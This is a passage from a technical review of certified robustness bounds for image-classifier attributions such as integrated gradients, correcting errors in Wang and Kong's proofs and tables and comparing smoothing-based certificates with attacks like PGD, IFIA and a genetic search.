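Its derivative with respect to cos θ is a²(a + c cos θ) divided by the cube of the denominator. This is zero at cos θ = −a/c. The derivative in Wang and Kong's proof has the same solution, but they report it as cos θ = 0. Substituting the correct value gives

cos(h(x), h(x + δ)) ≥ √(1 − a²/‖h‖₂²)

This is Corollary 2 with a as the Euclidean bound, so it gives no limit on the angle once a reaches ‖h‖₂. For h = (1, 0) and a = 0.5, the shift (0, 0.5) gives a cosine of 0.894, and the shift (−0.25, 0.433), which has the same length, gives 0.866.

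The theorem itself also fails, since it covers every bounded function g and at least one such function violates its bound. Take two features, M = 1 and s = 0.1, and let v be the unit vector (−0.4, 0.917). Let g equal −v in the part of the first ball outside the second, v in the part of the second outside the first, and (0.511, 0.102) in the overlap. The averages of g over the first and second balls are then (0.5, 0) and (0.42, 0.183), and their cosine is 0.917, which is below the claimed lower bound of 0.928.

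If the published formula gives a value T, the corrected one gives √(2 − 1/T²). A claimed 0.9 becomes about 0.875, and a claimed 0.8 becomes about 0.661. At 0.707 the corrected value reaches zero, and below that there is no guarantee. In Wang and Kong's tables of lower bounds, the averages run from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet, so an image with any of these values has no guarantee. Anyone who wants to use the numbers should first check for a later version of the paper or an erratum.

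### Radii and dimensions

The MNIST values are also higher than the formula allows. With r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, about 95.5 per cent of each ball lies outside the other, so a is 1.91M. Averaging cannot make h longer than M, so even the uncorrected formula cannot give a value above 0.46. Yet Wang and Kong report averages of 0.51, 0.59 and 0.64 for their three networks at this setting. Either the M they used was smaller than the longest attribution, or they underestimated how much of each ball lies outside the other.

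The table shows what the corrected formula requires for ε = 0.5 in the best case, where all noisy attributions are identical and have length M.

| Images | Features | Overlap of the balls at r = 3.5 | Smallest radius for any angular limit | Smallest radius for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 4.5% | 10.4 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | under 0.01% | 21 | 50 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | practically none | 144 | 351 |

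Wang and Kong list much smaller radii for a cosine of 0.9 at this perturbation size, about 5 on MNIST and 75 on ImageNet. They obtain these radii by solving their bound for r, and the formula in their main text also omits a square root that appears in the proof. The corrected condition for a cosine of at least T is

2sM ≤ ‖h‖₂ √(1 − T²)

The radii in the last column all correspond to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9 per feature. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise this large overwhelms the image, and the noisy attributions are unlikely to agree as assumed in the table.

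The noise required shrinks in proportion to the perturbation. For ε = 0.1, getting any limit on the angle requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.074, or 19 of the 255 intensity steps. Noise of this size may leave a photograph recognisable, but the gradient must also keep roughly the same direction across the noisy copies.

### Justifying the limit on length

Completeness fixes the sum of the integrated gradients scores but does not bound their Euclidean length. For example, the scores (100, −99) sum to 1 and have a length of about 141. Wang and Kong describe integrated gradients as well bounded because of completeness, but M needs a separate justification.

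An upper bound on the logit's Lipschitz constant also bounds the norm of the saliency map, because no gradient has a larger norm. For IG with a black baseline, the bound is the same constant multiplied by the largest absolute feature value in any noisy copy. This value can exceed 1, since the noise moves pixels outside their normal range. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so IG requires a different approach in that case. Overestimating the Lipschitz constant increases the bound on the shift by the same factor.

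Scaling each noisy attribution to length 1 before averaging is simpler, because it makes M equal to 1 for every method. The length of h then measures how well the noisy attributions agree in direction. It is 1 if they all point the same way and close to zero if they point in unrelated directions. But scaling changes the attribution, because inputs with small gradients count as much in the average as those with large ones.

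The calculation takes much less computation than methods that need second derivatives. Wang and Kong average 100,000 noisy attributions for each bound and report about 15 seconds per image for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A sampled average tends to be slightly too long because random differences between samples do not cancel completely. For vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions, the average of 100,000 samples has a length of about 0.003. A rigorous bound must subtract an allowance for this error from the measured length of h.

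### Center smoothing

A few very long attributions can dominate an average. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the average with a centre, which removes the need for M. The method adds Gaussian noise to the input, computes the output for each noisy copy, and looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. The smoothed output is the centre of this ball, so moving an output that lies far outside the ball does not change the result.

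Suppose a ball of radius R around the centre for x contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every permitted x + δ. Then the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs at x + δ has a radius of at most R. The first ball contains more than half of these outputs and the second contains at least half, so the two must share a point. By the triangle inequality, their centres are at most 2R apart.

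To find R, it is enough to sample around x. With Gaussian noise, an event that has probability p at x has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

at any permitted x + δ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To contain more than half of the outputs after the perturbation, the ball must contain more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of them before it. That share is 69 per cent for ε = σ/2 and 84 per cent for ε = σ.

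The exact centre is hard to compute for many distance functions, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the limit from 2R to 3R. They then draw new samples to check that the ball still contains close to half of the outputs. If it doesn't, the procedure abstains, returning no smoothed output for that input.

Their certificates have a confidence of 99 per cent, which means the procedure has at most a 1 per cent chance of drawing random samples that lead it to issue a false certificate. A correct certificate covers every permitted perturbation, not just 99 per cent of them.

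Cosine distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Two successive turns of 45 degrees have cosine distances of 0.29 each, but the total turn of 90 degrees has a distance of 1. Kumar and Goldstein therefore use a weaker inequality that multiplies the sum of the two shorter distances by a constant, which is 2 for cosine distance. Applying this inequality at every step of the argument turns 3R into 10R.

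Wang and Kong tested the method on smoothed saliency maps for an MNIST network trained with IG-NORM. The bound on cosine distance was 1.207 for ε = 0.1 and rose to 1.998 for ε = 0.5. These distances correspond to angles of 102 and about 176 degrees, so none of the bounds rules out an attribution at right angles to the original.

Part of this looseness comes from the choice of distance. Angles, unlike cosine distance, satisfy the triangle inequality, so one could apply center smoothing to angles and convert the result to a cosine distance. The limit of 3R is then below 90 degrees if R is below 30 degrees. For ε = σ, this requires slightly more than 84 per cent of the noisy attributions to lie within 30 degrees of the centre.

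### Keeping the most important features

Many users care more about which features have the highest scores than about how far the whole vector turns. Levine and colleagues therefore bound the top-K overlap. They add Gaussian noise to copies of the input, take the absolute gradient at each copy, scale the scores to between 0 and 1, and average the results.

Their lemma limits how far each averaged score can move. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, no score changes by more than ε/σ. A higher score can fall by this amount while a lower one rises by it, so the order of two scores h_i and h_j is safe if

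Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_i) − 2ε/σ) ≥ h_j

For instance, if ε is a tenth of σ, a score of 0.6 is certain to stay at least as high as any score now below 0.52.

At least 80 of the top 100 features are guaranteed to remain if the perturbation cannot lift the 120th score above the 80th. If fewer than 80 remained, at least 21 features would have to enter the top 100 from below, and at least one of them would have started at rank 121 or lower. But the first 80 features would all still score higher than that one, so they would be in the top 100 too. In general, the test for keeping i of the top K features compares the scores at ranks i and 2K − i.

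Sampling adds an error to every score. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the 50 noisy copies usually recommended for SmoothGrad give an error allowance of 0.395 at 95 per cent confidence. The allowance applies to both scores, so they would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, the allowance falls to 0.031. The certificate compares the sampled map for x with the exact average at each perturbed input, so comparing two sampled maps requires a further allowance for the second map.

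Even with 8,192 noisy copies, the guarantees for ordinary averaged gradients were practically useless. Levine and colleagues therefore set a chosen share of the highest-scoring features in each noisy map to one and the rest to zero, and call the average of these maps Sparsified SmoothGrad. Each feature's score is then the fraction of noisy copies in which it is in that top share, regardless of how large its gradient is. If the maps keep the top K/2 features, the perturbation is small compared with the noise, and there are many samples, a feature whose median rank is in the top K/2 will stay in the top K.

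With ResNet-50 and 64 ImageNet images, this version gave nontrivial guarantees for the top 20 per cent of features at a perturbation size of only 0.03 in L2 norm. A perturbation of that size could change one colour value by about eight intensity steps, or every value in the image by about a fiftieth of a step. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) note in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that later work has tightened the overlap bound and extended it from L2 to other norms.

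### Certifying single pixels

Anani and colleagues object to guarantees that give one number per image. Such a number does not show which pixels are stable and cannot be displayed as a map. A few unstable pixels can also affect it disproportionately. For example, a Euclidean bound may be large because a few scores could change a lot, even if the rest of the map hardly moves.

They instead label the top K per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant in each noisy copy. For each pixel, they then test whether one label has a probability above a threshold τ. If so, they certify that label for every perturbation of L2 length less than

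R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

If neither label passes the test, the method abstains for that pixel and shows it in grey. An attacker may still be unable to change a grey pixel's label, but the samples do not establish this.

With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the certified radius is 0.10. If a label's probability is above 0.75 at x, it stays above one half throughout this radius, so the more common label cannot change. The probability can still fall below 0.75, and the method may then abstain at the perturbed input. A certified pixel can therefore turn grey, but it will not switch from important to unimportant unless sampling error makes the test give a wrong result.

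The threshold also determines how many samples are needed. Anani and colleagues use 100 noisy copies and a confidence of 99.9 per cent. Even agreement among all 100 copies establishes only that the probability exceeds about 0.93, which is why certification fell to zero for all methods at τ = 0.95.

The experiments covered 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, four of them convolutional networks and one the transformer ViT-B/16. Two of the methods did not run on the transformer. The test set was 100 images that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder images.

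At a radius of 0.10, most gradient-based methods certified almost no pixels when they computed scores directly for the input. On ResNet-18, these included the saliency map, input times gradient and IG. The best results came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network according to fixed rules, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. RISE used 6,000 masks for each attribution, so certifying an image with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 passes through the network.

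Most methods certified more pixels when they computed scores at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged the resulting coarse map. But a high percentage of certified pixels can be misleading. In the convolutional networks, the saliency map at that layer was among the most stable attributions because it produced almost the same grid pattern for every input. Anani and colleagues combined four images of different classes into one and counted how many of the pixels certified as important fell in the image of the target class. The saliency map did no better than chance on this test. LRP and RISE gave the best balance between stability and correct location when the methods scored the input directly.

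Kumar and Goldstein argue that when pixels are certified separately, the uncertainty of the individual tests accumulates in large images and leaves many pixels undecided. For all the certificates for an image to hold together with 99.9 per cent confidence, each of its 50,176 pixels can have an error probability of only about 2 in 100 million. However, the number of samples required grows slowly with the number of values covered. In the error formula that Levine and colleagues use, covering 150,528 scores at once takes only about four times as many samples as covering one.

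Pixel certificates also give a guarantee for the whole image. If they all hold simultaneously and certify 60 of the top 100 pixels as important, at least 60 of those 100 remain labeled important under every permitted perturbation. They do not limit how much the scores change, so they cannot replace a Euclidean or cosine bound for someone who uses the scores' numerical values.

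## How close the bounds come to the changes that attacks find

In 2023, Wang and Kong compared their bounds with the results of more than 10 million attacks. For integrated gradients (IG), the average change from the attacks was 4 to 95 per cent of the average bound, depending on the dataset, the training method and the perturbation size. A low percentage can mean a loose bound or a weak attack, and the published averages are rarely enough to tell which.

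### Networks and attacks

Wang and Kong used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They used a smaller network, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, for the MNIST digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained six versions of each, one with each of these methods: adversarial training (AT), TRADES, IG-NORM, TRADES with IGR, AdvAAT, and ART. AdvAAT encourages the attributions of an image and its attacked copy to correlate, and ART encourages an attribution to resemble the image itself.

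The attack under an L2 limit was projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps. Each step moves the image in the direction that most raises the classification loss, then brings it back within the limit if it has moved outside. The attack under an L-infinity limit was IFIA, from Ghorbani and colleagues, with 200 steps. It is designed to push the highest-scoring pixels out of the top k, where k was 100 for the two greyscale datasets and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The distances were averaged over 20 attacks on each image, then over the dataset. The tests also included a set of flower photographs and 5,000 ImageNet images.

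The table shows some of the results for IG. The bounds are the uncorrected first-order ones, and the last column gives the share of attacks that exceeded the Euclidean bound.

| Dataset and training | Limit | Average change found | Average bound | Found / bound | Angle found | Angle bound | Attacks above bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, AT | L2, 0.05 | 0.0659 | 0.0700 | 94% | 10.1° | 13.0° | 2.19% |
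| Fashion-MNIST, AdvAAT | L2, 0.05 | 0.1115 | 0.1735 | 64% | 5.9° | 9.4° | 6.20% |
| MNIST, AT | L2, 0.05 | 0.0685 | 0.1537 | 45% | 3.7° | 7.1° | 2.25% |
| CIFAR-10, AT | L2, 0.1 | 0.0392 | 0.2532 | 15% | 2.7° | 4.8° | 0.09% |
| ImageNet, standard | L2, 0.1 | 0.1049 | 0.1923 | 55% | 7.8° | 8.1° | 3.06% |
| ImageNet, AT | L2, 0.1 | 0.1077 | 0.1588 | 68% | 3.5° | 5.2° | 3.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, AT | L-infinity, 0.05 | 0.0990 | 0.2802 | 35% | 19.0° | 55.2° | 0 |
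| CIFAR-10, AT | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.0894 | 0.1200 | 75% | 6.1° | 6.4° | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, AT | L-infinity, 0.1 | 0.4058 | 0.7649 | 53% | 26.6° | 45.3° | 0 |

Wang and Kong report results with and without requiring the label to stay the same. For IG on CIFAR-10, the two sets of averages agree to every printed digit, so either the attacks hardly ever changed a label or the experiments did not separate the two cases.

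### Attacks above the first-order bound

The violations show that IG is not linear throughout the ball. Wang and Kong read the low percentages as support for their linearity assumption, but these are percentages of attacks. If 6.2 per cent of attacks exceed the bound, the true maximum exceeds it for at least 6.2 per cent of images. The share of images could be far higher, because with 20 attacks per image, one success on every image would amount to only 5 per cent of attacks.

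No L-infinity attack exceeded its bound. This is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because the bound may be well above the first-order maximum, in which case some nonlinearity could go unnoticed.

No attack exceeded the corrected bound, which on most networks is only slightly higher than the uncorrected one. But for adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the correction raises the average L2 bound from 0.1588 to 0.5221. Wherever the correction raises the bound, the perturbation εv₁ attains the new value, so the true maximum for every image is at least the difference between the two bounds. The average true maximum is therefore at least 0.5221 − 0.1588, or 0.36. PGD found an average change of 0.11, less than a third of that.

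The angular bounds in the table use the uncorrected distance. With the corrected distance, the ImageNet bound would rise from 5.2 degrees to about 17 degrees.

### Attacks with a different aim

Neither attack maximises the distance that the theorems bound. PGD searches for a wrong prediction and doesn't take the attribution into account. IFIA targets the attribution, but it can succeed by swapping the ranks of pixels with nearly equal scores, which barely changes the Euclidean distance or the angle. Averaging over the 20 attacks lowers the measured change further. If one attack moves an attribution by 0.5 and the other 19 move it by 0.1, the average is 0.12, but the worst case is at least 0.5.

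The attack ignores the attribution, and this alone could account for the low percentages on CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit. For the network trained with TRADES and IGR, PGD reached 0.0240 out of 0.1692, or 14 per cent. If IG were exactly linear, some perturbation would reach the bound, but a random perturbation of length ε would change the attribution by only about ε‖A‖_F/√d. The L-infinity bound of 0.5236 is an upper limit on ε‖A‖_F, so the typical change would be at most 0.5236/√3072, or 0.009, which is less than 6 per cent of the L2 bound. An attack that ignores the attribution might therefore do somewhat better than a random perturbation and still reach only 14 per cent.

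The results also contain direct evidence that PGD missed larger changes. When the L2 limit on CIFAR-10 doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the average change it found fell for three of the six networks, including from 0.073 to 0.050 for ART. The largest possible change cannot fall when the limit rises, because every perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2.

The adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network is the best case for the first-order L2 bound, which is fairly tight there at ε = 0.05. The changes that attacks found average 94 per cent of the bound. A few very large violations could raise this average even if most changes were small, but the corrected bound limits how much they can contribute. No attack exceeded the corrected bound, which averages 0.0869, and the first-order bound averages 0.0700, so the parts of the changes above the first-order bound average at most 0.0169. Without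 those parts, the average change is still at least 0.0490, which is 70 per cent of the first-order bound.

The percentage falls for larger perturbations. On the same network it is 77 per cent at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, it falls from 75 per cent at 4/255 to 65 per cent at 8/255 and 53 per cent at 0.1. The attribution may flatten out as the perturbation grows, making the linear estimate too high, or the attacks may find a smaller share of the change that a larger region allows.

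### The smallest gap

To show that the bounds are tight, Wang and Kong report the smallest difference, over all images in a dataset, between the bound and the change that an attack finds. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under the L2 limit of 0.1, the smallest difference is 0.0004, but the average is 0.214, more than 500 times as large.

The smallest gap among thousands of images describes only one image, and the bound for that image may not be tight. If an attribution hardly responds to perturbations, its bound might be 0.0005 and the change found 0.0001. The gap would then be only 0.0004, although the bound is five times the change found. Reporting the ratio of change to bound for each image would avoid this problem. Wang and Kong also plot the distribution of the gaps and point out that most are close to zero, but small gaps show that the bounds are tight only if the bounds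 are much larger than the gaps.

They take the smallest gaps all being positive as a sign that no perturbed attribution violates the bounds. But the gap uses the average of the 20 attacks on each image, and that average can stay below the bound even if several of the attacks exceed it.

### The ratio that the correction hides

Wang and Kong had already computed a better measure of tightness, the ratio q of the change that εv₁ produces to σ₁ε. Their correction factor c is the larger of 1 and q, so the results do not show values of q below 1.

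For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average bound is 0.2532 before the correction and 0.2533 after it, so q is rarely much above 1. For a typical image, it could still be 0.98 or 0.2. At 0.98, some perturbation would almost reach the bound, and PGD would have missed about 85 per cent of the possible change. At 0.2, the attribution would respond far less in that direction than its Jacobian predicts, and the bound might be loose. Publishing q would help considerably in distinguishing these cases and would require no extra computation.

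### The linearisation error

Wang and Kong measured an error of 0.07 to 0.09 for the linear approximation of IG on CIFAR-10. This error matters most for small perturbations. At an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the six average bounds range from 0.075 to 0.120, so an error of that size would be about as large as the bound.

The error also varies surprisingly little with the perturbation size. If an attribution is smooth, halving a small perturbation should cut the error to about a quarter. The nearly constant error might come from perturbations that cross sharply curved regions, or from a mistake in the numerical Jacobian. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

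### Inconsistencies in the published tables

First-order bounds are proportional to ε, so anyone can check the listed perturbation sizes by comparing columns. Three do not fit.

| Results for IG | Listed size | Size that fits |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.3 | 0.5 for both distances and angles |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, L2 | 0.2 | 0.15 for distances, 0.2 for angles |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, without the label condition | 0.25 | 0.1 for both |

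The supplement gives 0.1 as the size for the experiments without the label condition, so 0.25 is probably a misprint. The other two errors affect the comparison with attacks. If Wang and Kong ran the CIFAR-10 attacks at 0.3, the bound for adversarial training should be 0.76 instead of 1.27. At 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST, the bound for the same training method should be 0.28 instead of 0.21, which means the attack reached 50% of the bound instead of 67%.

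The MNIST rows for ART and AdvAAT also appear to be swapped between the main paper and the supplement. In the main paper, the L2 bounds at 0.05 are 0.3591 for ART and 0.3269 for AdvAAT. The supplement's bounds at 0.1 are exactly double these values, but with the names reversed.

In four results, the listed smallest gap is larger than the average gap, which is impossible. The one for adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST at 0.2 makes sense once the average bound is corrected to 0.28. The other three concern L-infinity attacks. For AdvAAT on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the average change of 0.0776 and the average bound of 0.0817 leave an average gap of 0.004, but the smallest gap is listed as 0.045. The attacks came closest to a bound in this result, reaching 95 per cent of it, but it should not count as evidence that the bounds are tight until somebody has checked the figures.

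The angular bounds raise further doubts. Their sines are proportional to the perturbation size, to the precision of the tables. Averages of angles computed separately for each image would not have proportional sines unless T/‖g(x)‖₂ were the same for every image, so Wang and Kong seem to have converted one average ratio into an angle at each size. Because the angle grows faster as the ratio rises, averaging the angles of individual images would give larger bounds. At the larger sizes, some images might have no angular bound.

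Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shows the same mismatch in attribution lengths as TRADES with IGR. The bounds imply a length of about 3.0 under the L2 limit and 1.1 under the L-infinity limit. The average L2 attack moved the attribution by 0.0392 and turned it by 2.7 degrees, which by the tangent argument suggests a length of no more than about 0.8. This is closer to 1.1 than to 3.0, but the reported average length of 3.47 supports the larger value.

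The same argument shows that, for any one image, an attack cannot come closer to the angular bound, measured by sines, than to the Euclidean bound, measured by distances. Yet the CIFAR-10 averages are 57 per cent of the bound for sines and 15 per cent for distances. Averaging could produce this difference only if short attributions, which turn easily, were much closer to their bounds than long ones. If the true length is about 1.1, the L2 bound on the angle should be nearly 14 degrees instead of 4.8.

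### Searches without gradients

No later comparison of these first-order bounds with attacks appears to have been published. Most of the certified methods that Anani and colleagues surveyed in 2025 use randomised smoothing, so they bound a different attribution. Wang and Kong also use smoothing in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), and they note that their guarantee becomes trivial if the limit on the attribution's size is extremely large. Later research on the attacks shows how much a weak search can miss.

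*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm, which needs only the inputs, predictions and attributions. It starts with 1,000 random perturbations and scores each by how much it changes the attribution, giving a negative score to any that change the label. The algorithm picks pairs of high-scoring perturbations, exchanges half their entries at random, and alters a few entries of the results, keeping everything within the allowed region. It repeats this 500 times.

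The score in the main comparison is the mean squared change, which is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of features. The search therefore targets the same distance that Wang and Kong bound. Huang and colleagues compared the search with random sampling on 100 images per dataset, allowing each method 500,000 samples.

| Dataset | Perturbation radius | Largest change, random sampling | Largest change, genetic algorithm |
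|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 15.2 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 38.5 | 328.1 |
| CelebA | 0.05 | 11.3 | 192.2 |

Half a million random samples thus found less than an eighth of the change on CIFAR-10 that the genetic algorithm found.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how rare such perturbations are. They counted a perturbation as harmful if the label stayed the same but the correlation between the original and perturbed attributions fell below 0.4. To estimate tiny probabilities, they set a series of increasingly strict thresholds so that about a tenth of the samples passed each one, then multiplied the fractions that passed. At each stage, they generated new samples by random walks from those that had passed. On CelebA, they estimated a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion from 35,000 samples. Plain random sampling would have needed about 10¹⁵ samples for the same accuracy.

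For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimated probability reached the lowest value that their program allows, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The genetic algorithm nevertheless found perturbations that lowered the correlation to 0.25 on average. If the scores in each map average close to zero, this corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Wang and Kong's bound for adversarial training is 12.9 degrees at nearly the same perturbation size, 8/255. The networks differ and the attribution methods may too, so the search result does not contradict this bound. But the difference is large enough that it would be worth running the same search on Wang and Kong's networks.

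### Searches with gradients

A search that follows the gradient of the attribution distance can use far fewer evaluations, but it needs second derivatives of the network with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that these derivatives make such tests computationally demanding.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) proposes a variant of IG and tests it with an attack that maximises cosine distance. The attack takes 100 steps from each of three starting points, one near the original image and two spread over the allowed region. A penalty discourages label changes, and if the label has still changed at the end, the attack shrinks the perturbation until the original label returns. For ReLU networks, the attack searches with softplus in place of ReLU to obtain useful second derivatives, but the paper measures the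 final change on the original network. The results therefore apply to the deployed model, which a bound for the smoothed network does not cover.

They compared this attack with 50 random perturbations on ImageNet images at an L-infinity limit of 0.1. For ordinary IG, the typical Euclidean change on a ResNet-101 was 0.69 with random perturbations and 2.04 with the attack. On the transformer EVA-02, it was 0.66 with random perturbations and 1.17 with the attack. Over all six networks, the attack produced 1.8 to 3.7 times as much change as random sampling.

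Part of the attack's advantage comes from its longer perturbations. The first-order maximum lies at a corner of the box, and a random point in a high-dimensional box typically has about 58 per cent of a corner's L2 length. Per unit of L2 length, the attack's advantage is a factor of 1.6 to 3.1. The attack could probably find larger Euclidean changes if it maximised Euclidean distance directly.

Myana and colleagues also derive a bound for their variant, but it depends on Lipschitz constants that they call "generally intractable" for deep networks, so they give no numerical value to compare with the attack. A first-order bound does not need these constants.

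### Separating the sources of looseness

Let T be the bound, F the largest change that the linear approximation allows, D* the true maximum and D the change that an attack finds. Then

T/D = (T/F) × (F/D*) × (D*/D)

The first factor measures the effect of the relaxation, the second measures the effect of nonlinearity, and the third measures the weakness of the attack. If the second factor is below 1, which is possible, the first-order maximum is too low.

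The earlier network φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(x₁ − x₂) shows how the factors combine. At the origin, with β = 10 and an L-infinity limit of 0.1, the Jacobian of the saliency map has 5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both T and F are 0.71, so the relaxation does not loosen the bound. The map can actually move by at most 0.54. An attack that tries to raise or lower the output changes only x₁, because the gradient is (1, 0), and it moves the map by 0.46, or 65 per cent of the bound. Nonlinearity accounts for a factor of 1.31 in this gap, and the weak attack for another 1.17.

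In a real network, the relaxation is the easiest factor to measure, because T and F depend only on the Jacobian at x. T and F are equal under an L2 limit without the label condition. Under an L-infinity limit, a search over corners gives a lower bound on F, and the semidefinite relaxation or its dual gives an upper bound. If the best corner reaches 0.50 and Theorem 2 gives 0.52, the relaxation cannot explain a large gap between the bound and the change an attack finds.

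Nonlinearity can be measured by applying the worst perturbation predicted by the linear theory, with both signs, and recording the unclipped ratio q for a range of sizes ε. If the attribution is smooth at x, q must approach 1 as ε approaches zero, and any other limit means that the program computes the Jacobian or the singular vector incorrectly. If q starts at 1 and falls as ε grows, the attribution flattens out in that direction. The remainder can still be large in other directions, so the test should also include perturbations from attacks.

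A third test shows whether an attack went in the wrong direction. For the perturbation δ that it found under an L2 limit,

D/T = (‖Aδ‖₂/(σ₁ε)) × (D/‖Aδ‖₂)

The first ratio is the share of the bound that δ would reach if the attribution were linear. The second measures the effect of nonlinearity for this δ. If an attack reaches 15 per cent of the bound with a first ratio of 0.15 and a second of 1, it missed the sensitive directions. If the ratios are reversed, the attack found those directions, but the attribution changed only 15 per cent as much as its Jacobian predicts. Computing both ratios takes only one more Jacobian-vector product per perturbation.

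A stronger attack would maximise the distance itself, starting from εv₁, −εv₁ and several random points, and keep the largest result instead of the average. If the search keeps the best point it has visited, starting from εv₁ guarantees a distance at least as large as the one produced by the perturbation used for the correction factor. A genetic algorithm could then help check whether the gradient search had stopped at a poor local maximum. None of these searches can establish the true maximum, D*, for a large network. On networks with a few inputs, a fine grid can approximate D* closely enough to estimate how much of it each attack typically finds.
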